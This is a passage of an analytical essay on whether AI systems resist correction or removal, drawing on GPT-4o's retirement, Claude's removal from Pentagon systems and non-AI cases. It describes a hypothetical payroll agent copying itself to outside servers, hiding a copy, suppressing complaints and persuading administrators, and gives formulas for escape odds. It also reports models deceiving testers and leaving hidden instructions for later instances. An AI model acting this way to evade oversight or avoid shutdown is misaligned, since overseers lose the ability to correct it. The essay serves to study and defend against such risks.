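OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, after people had been using the older model for 15 months. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that paying customers protested and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) says these users wanted more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

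OpenAI then made its newer models warmer and gave users more control over their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT, 190 days after its first attempt. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the remaining demand because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

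The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would remain available through the API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI wasn't trying to remove GPT-4o for most of those 190 days, so this isn't a good example of lasting resistance. It also isn't clear how faulty the model was after OpenAI removed the April update. OpenAI said it retired the model because of low use and better alternatives. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. That style sounds like a milder form of the fault OpenAI corrected in April.

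Whether GPT-4o contributed to its own survival depends on what "equally useful" means in the substitution test. If warmth is part of a chatbot's usefulness, the ordinary program has to be just as warm. Users would then have protested just as much at losing it, so the model contributed nothing to its survival. If usefulness covers only the quality of the answers, the ordinary program could have no warmth at all. OpenAI could probably have withdrawn that program with much less protest, so the model would have caused most of the delay.

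GPT-4o's conduct seems to have contributed, since the way it talked was much of what people wanted back. But this was far from strategy, because GPT-4o talked warmly to people before anyone planned to retire it, and it didn't need to know about the plan for the warmth to have its effect. Customers have also fought for products that have no conduct at all. Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe in 1985 and brought it back after 79 days of complaints.

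A strategic system would behave differently when someone threatened to remove it. For example, it might be warmer to the people deciding its future or encourage users to protest. Looking for such a change is a better way to tell whether users' attachment or the system's own strategy kept it running than measuring how long it lasted.

### Claude in US defence systems

The US government's removal of Claude, Anthropic's model, from its defence systems shows how much dependence on a model can slow its withdrawal on its own, because no fault in Claude prompted the removal.

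Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, PBS reported. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

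Until then, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to work on the military's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled telling the defence secretary that an outage or a refusal by the software could put troops at risk. In a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), he said the leadership was alarmed to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

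Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but the rest of the transition is harder. The replacement needs security approval, staff have to disconnect each integration separately, and people who know Claude's typical mistakes have to learn another model's. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

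Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building automated tasks with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Palantir, a defence software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and had to rebuild them. Some officials went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that just starting the transition in operations in Iran would take more than a month.

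The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying it was a mistake to rely on one model. On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. The substitutes came from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

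Both men had reason to make the work sound easy, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. But even if they exaggerated, the work took roughly seven months. A contractor quoted by Air Force Times in March had expected certification of a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months.

The order's legal status is less settled. The government had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, so there were two court cases. In August a judge in California called the designation illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In the other case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Five weeks later, Morse (2026) wrote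 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

The substitution test has a clear result here, because Microsoft Office, Kahn's example, is an ordinary program without goals and also takes months to get through the Pentagon's approvals. Nobody has reported Claude doing anything to delay its removal. It contributed by being good at its work, which made people want to keep it.

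### Why some delays lasted years and others months

| System | First known fault | First attempt at correction | Main obstacles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Bugs, from 2000 | Sub-postmasters' complaints, from 2000 | Liability, presumed accuracy | Judgment in 2019, convictions quashed in 2024 |
| Robodebt | Unlawful method, late 2014 | Tribunal rulings, from 2017 | Expected savings, liability | Stopped in November 2019 |
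| GPT-4o, April update | Flattery, April 2025 | Rollback, 28 April 2025 | None of note | Withdrawn within days |
| GPT-4o, whole model | People-pleasing style, disputed | Removal, August 2025 | Attachment | Left ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Claude at the Pentagon | None | Order, 27 February 2026 | No approved substitute | Replaced by October 2026, according to Palantir |

The long delays happened where the people with the authority to correct the system were defending it. At the Post Office and in the Australian government, admitting the fault would have exposed the organisation to compensation claims and some of its leaders to disgrace. OpenAI and the Pentagon's leadership wanted their systems gone, and the people who objected could only delay their removal. Four organisations are too few to prove a rule, but the difference in delay is large, and the programs' abilities don't explain it,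 since the two that lasted longest couldn't plan at all.

Liability is particularly harmful because it grows while people wait. Suppose an official discovers a fault that would cost £10 million to put right today, and the bill rises by £2 million a year. There is a 5% chance each year that an outsider proves the fault, and the official expects to change jobs in four years. The chance of exposure before then is

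1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

So the official has about an 81% chance of leaving before anyone finds out, and the next person inherits an £18 million bill. Waiting may suit each person who holds the job, even though it harms the organisation. The payroll firm's finance director could have the same incentive to wait after learning that the agent had been underpaying people.

It is harder to tell how much sunk cost mattered. People often keep a bad project going because they can't bear to have wasted money they can't get back. The Post Office might have felt this about Horizon, since the government had cancelled a large part of the original project in 1999, but fear of liability explains its behaviour just as well. At the Pentagon, staff would have to rebuild tools that worked, which is a future cost and therefore, unlike a sunk cost, a sensible thing to worry about.

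The presumption that computers are accurate may be weaker for language models, because most people who use them have seen them make things up. But a payroll agent's mistakes appear as figures on a payslip, and an employee who questions a chatbot's tax advice might never think to question the amount of tax deducted.

Attachment to a system and the lack of a substitute are closely related. OpenAI couldn't comfortably retire GPT-4o until it had a replacement that people found pleasant to talk to, and the Pentagon couldn't drop Claude until it had approved a replacement that did the work. Language models may be easier to replace than programs like Horizon, because they all take instructions in ordinary words and several companies sell good ones. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting, whereas no rival had anything like Horizon ready to install in thousands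 of post offices.

### Where the test gives no clear verdict

The substitution test can miss real resistance when the institution's own delays are longer than the delay the resistance causes. Suppose a firm's purchasing rules mean that replacing any payroll system takes three years. The payroll agent hides a spare copy of itself, and the firm takes a year to find it while waiting for the new system. The agent and an ordinary program would both be gone in three years, so the agent's contribution under the formula is zero, even though it resisted. An investigator would have to look at what the system did as well as how long it lasted.

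The comparison also becomes harder to make as AI systems become more useful. Ordinary programs can run payroll, but none can read and summarise thousands of intelligence reports. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel had a tool without goals or plans, but it was far less useful. For work like that, the only equally useful comparison may be another AI system or a large team of people, and neither is free of goals and plans as Horizon was.

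Another difficulty in estimating how much a model delays correction is deciding how much of the organisation to hold fixed. Many sub-postmasters who rang the Horizon helpline later said that staff had told them nobody else was having the same trouble. Suppose a language model had answered those calls and, seeing only one caller's accounts at a time, had honestly said the same thing. It would have added no delay compared with the human helpline, which was already giving callers the same false reassurance, but it might have added years compared with having no helpline. The payroll agent also answers the mailbox where complaints about it arrive, so whether it keeps itself in use longer depends partly on who would otherwise have read them.

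## Does slow institutional response lower the skill a model needs?

A slow organisation gives a clumsy system more chances. Suppose the payroll agent tries to copy itself to a rented server and fails. An alert administrator would see the failed attempt and shut the agent down that afternoon. If the administrator instead opens a support ticket that nobody reads, the agent can try again next week. Skill and institutional inertia can therefore both contribute to the same outcome, although they are rival explanations in the substitution test.

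### Repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt to escape correction succeeds, and s the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop the system. If the attempt fails and nobody stops the system, it is back where it started. Its chance of ever succeeding, P, is therefore

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − s)P

which rearranges to

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − s))

The numbers below are only illustrative. The middle row shows the system from the five-step example with a 60% chance of success at each step, and the bottom row shows the one with a 90% chance.

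| Chance of success per attempt | People always stop it after a failure | Half the time | One time in 10 | One time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 7.8% | 8% | 14% | 46% | 89% |
| 59% | 59% | 74% | 94% | 99% |

For the system in the middle row, changing s can move the overall chance of success from small to nearly even, at 46%. If people stopped it after half of its failures, it would have to raise its chance per attempt from 7.8% to about 30% to reach the same 46%, which means succeeding at each step 78% of the time instead of 60%. A slower institutional response can thus help a system as much as a large improvement in its skill.

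The formula allows unlimited attempts, but with p at 7.8% and s at 0.1, the system succeeds or people stop it after about six attempts on average. If it could make only five attempts, its chance of success would be 28%.

Some skill is still necessary, because P is zero whenever p is zero. A payroll agent that doesn't know anyone might remove it makes no attempts to resist, however slowly the firm responds.

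The formula also assumes that p never changes. A system that learned from its failures would do better than the formula predicts, though current models seem to be poor at this. People can also learn from the system's failures. Suppose a firm stops the system after only one failure in ten but always closes the security hole it tried to use, which halves the system's chance of success on the next attempt. The system's overall chance of success falls from 46% to about 14%, the same as at a firm that stops it half the time and fixes nothing. An organisation that is unwilling to remove a system can therefore still protect itself fairly well by fixing security holes.

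Attempts may not be independent, either. If the bank blocks all payments to foreign accounts, the hundredth payment will fail for the same reason as the first. But a firm that is careless with passwords is probably also slow to read its logs, so the firms where each attempt is most likely to succeed will often be the ones least likely to stop the system.

People also can't respond to a failure they don't see, so s is really a product:

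s = chance that people notice a failure × chance that they then stop the system

If a firm notices 40% of failures and acts on a quarter of those, s is 0.1. Noticing twice as many would lower the system's chance from 46% to 30%, while acting on every failure the firm already notices would lower it to 17%. This firm would gain more from making someone responsible for acting on failures than from better monitoring.

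*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* gives examples of both kinds of lapse at AI companies. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward, so training pushed it towards the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, said he wrote a memo after a major security incident calling the company's protection against theft "egregiously insufficient", and that human resources then warned him about his concerns. Neither case involved an AI resisting correction, and the essay includes them because they were embarrassing, so we can't infer a typical value of s from them. But they suggest that s can be low even at companies that know a lot about AI.

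### A stronger model in the same position

When removal is slow, an AI's access can also last until a more capable model replaces it. An upgraded payroll agent, for example, inherits the access that the firm granted to its weaker predecessor. The old model doesn't have to plan this or know about it.

Suppose the agent makes one attempt a year and nobody stops it. Its first model succeeds at each of the five steps 60% of the time, the next year's model 75% and the third year's 90%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

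1 − (0.92 × 0.76 × 0.41) ≈ 71%

If the firm had withdrawn the agent's access after the first attempt, the chance would have been 8%.

This argument holds only if the later model has the same fault or a similar one. That is quite likely when the same company trains both models on the same measure. If the company still judges its payroll models by the number of open discrepancies, a better model may delete records more efficiently. But if the new model reconciles the records properly, replacing the old one corrected the fault.

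In AISI's simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's models attempted more with each release. A customer who gave each new model the same access as the last would have become safer with Anthropic's upgrade and less safe with OpenAI's.

A developer can catch a worse model before customers get it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it because the model had regressed on deception and on seeking authorisation, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without asking or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less lazy, so customers might well have found it more useful. This is good evidence that testing can stop a fault from reaching thousands of firms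 at once, at least when the model doesn't hide the fault from its testers.

A fault can also pass through an agent's notes. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes 27 cases in which an unreleased OpenAI model, while summarising a long task during training, in effect wrote hidden instructions for the instance of itself that would continue the work. In some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, models told later instances to lie. Those instances were copies of the same model, but a firm that upgraded to a new model mid-task would presumably give it the same notes.

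The successor argument is weaker when an organisation runs a model on its own servers, because the organisation may be as slow to upgrade the model as to remove it, and so may keep a weak model for years. At the Pentagon, for example, any replacement on a classified network needs security approval. The argument applies mainly where a supplier updates the model remotely, because the customer's slowness then delays the removal of the model's access but not its upgrade.

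None of this refutes the testable version of the strategic view, because the weak model didn't resist anything and any real resistance came from a later model with more strategic skill. A firm could reduce the danger of such a handover by making permissions expire whenever the model changes, so that someone has to decide again what the new model may do.

### Persuading the people in charge

A system could also lower s by persuading people not to stop it. Current models are very good at one kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they had. The human persuaders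 included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more.

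The AI's advantage on policy seems to come more from speed and knowledge than from strategy. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

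*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, also suggests that persuasion needs little strategy. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments still reduced belief by about 12 points when it wasn't instructed to persuade, and the researchers detected no loss of effect. The effect was credibly weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. So a payroll agent might persuade an auditor without planning to, by answering a question about missing records with dozens of confident statements about tax law.

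Covert persuasion has worked much less well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

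Most of the difference probably comes from attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Someone who takes part in an open conversation about a policy receives the whole argument. The covert chatbot had to argue discreetly and wait for the subject to arise, which may not happen often when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. If the whole gap comes from how much argument people received, eight weeks of covert persuasion delivered about a twentieth as much argument as one open conversation.

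Getting attention is just as hard outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign's chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections got a response from only 1.7% of the voters they targeted. Of those who responded, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

An administrator is much easier to reach than a voter because she has to read the payroll agent's messages about work. She may also argue with the agent less than she would with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Many apparently saw no point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change.

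But someone deciding whether to remove a system usually has a reason to distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short message saying ChatGPT was biased against a person's political party made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for conspiracy theories. This substantially increased belief in the theories, but later corrections reversed the effect. An administrator can check claims about wages against bank records, which is easier than checking most claims about economic policy.

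The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A system that needed a manager's support for six years would have to keep renewing that support, but a system might need only one favourable decision, such as postponing its replacement until the next budget.

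Suppose, for illustration, that these shifts in opinion carried over to decisions about stopping an AI system. The 21-point shift from an open conversation would reduce s from 0.5 to 0.29, raising the chance of eventual success from 14% to 23% for a system with a p of 7.8%. The 1-point shift from a covert campaign would make almost no difference.

### Does inertia end by itself?

Defenders of the strategic view have a good answer to the argument from slow institutions, which is that institutions tend to overcome their inertia when they face no adversary, because evidence of the fault accumulates and nothing suppresses it. A strategic system would hide the evidence, discredit people who complained and find new allies as the old ones left. An ordinary faulty program does none of this, so it should become harder to defend every year.

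A simple model of this is

years until people act = complaints needed / (complaints per year × share that reaches the people in charge)

If managers act after 30 complaints and employees make 10 a year, the payroll agent stays in use for three years. Hiding 90% of the complaints would extend that to 30 years.

The historical cases only partly support this answer. All three delays ended, Robodebt's after almost five years, GPT-4o's after 190 days and Horizon's after 19 years, and neither Robodebt nor Horizon did anything to prolong its own. But senior staff suppressed the evidence about Horizon, maintaining that its data was accurate although they knew about its bugs. They could plan, conceal information and recover from setbacks, so the program benefited from strategic competence it lacked.

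Evidence from separate cases also has to reach someone who can combine it. Horizon's helpline and the tribunal that heard Robodebt cases both dealt with one person at a time. Thousands of people can have evidence of a fault for years without making the system any harder for the institution to defend.

Medicines are a much larger sample of faulty products without goals. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of six years between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Regulators did not act faster when the first report came sooner after launch. This counts against the idea that institutions stop delaying once the evidence is available.

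Some of the delays were far longer. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 medicines that regulators withdrew because of deaths. The longest delay was 56 years, from the first reported death from phenobarbital in 1929 to its withdrawal in Sweden in 1985. Only 26 of the 95 had been withdrawn in every country that sold them, and 16 remained on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

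Keeping a drug on the market despite some deaths can be reasonable if it prevents more deaths than it causes, so not all of this delay was inertia. On the other hand, both samples contain only drugs that at least one country eventually withdrew, so they can't show how often harmful products are never withdrawn, and they may make inertia look more temporary than it is.

An AI system can also suppress evidence without any strategy. If the payroll agent marks most of the complaints in its mailbox as resolved, so that only three a year reach the managers, the managers will take 10 years to act instead of three years. An automatic reply that closed the same complaints would have the same effect, so the agent would still pass the substitution test by being no worse than an ordinary program.

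Even if institutions always act eventually, they may act too late if models improve in the meantime. Claude Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Opus 4 and was far better at copying a model to another server. The median delay for the withdrawn drugs was six years. If the payroll agent's maker upgraded it every nine months, a firm that took six years to remove it would have used eight models by then. If just one of them combined the original fault with enough strategic skill, it could resist removal.
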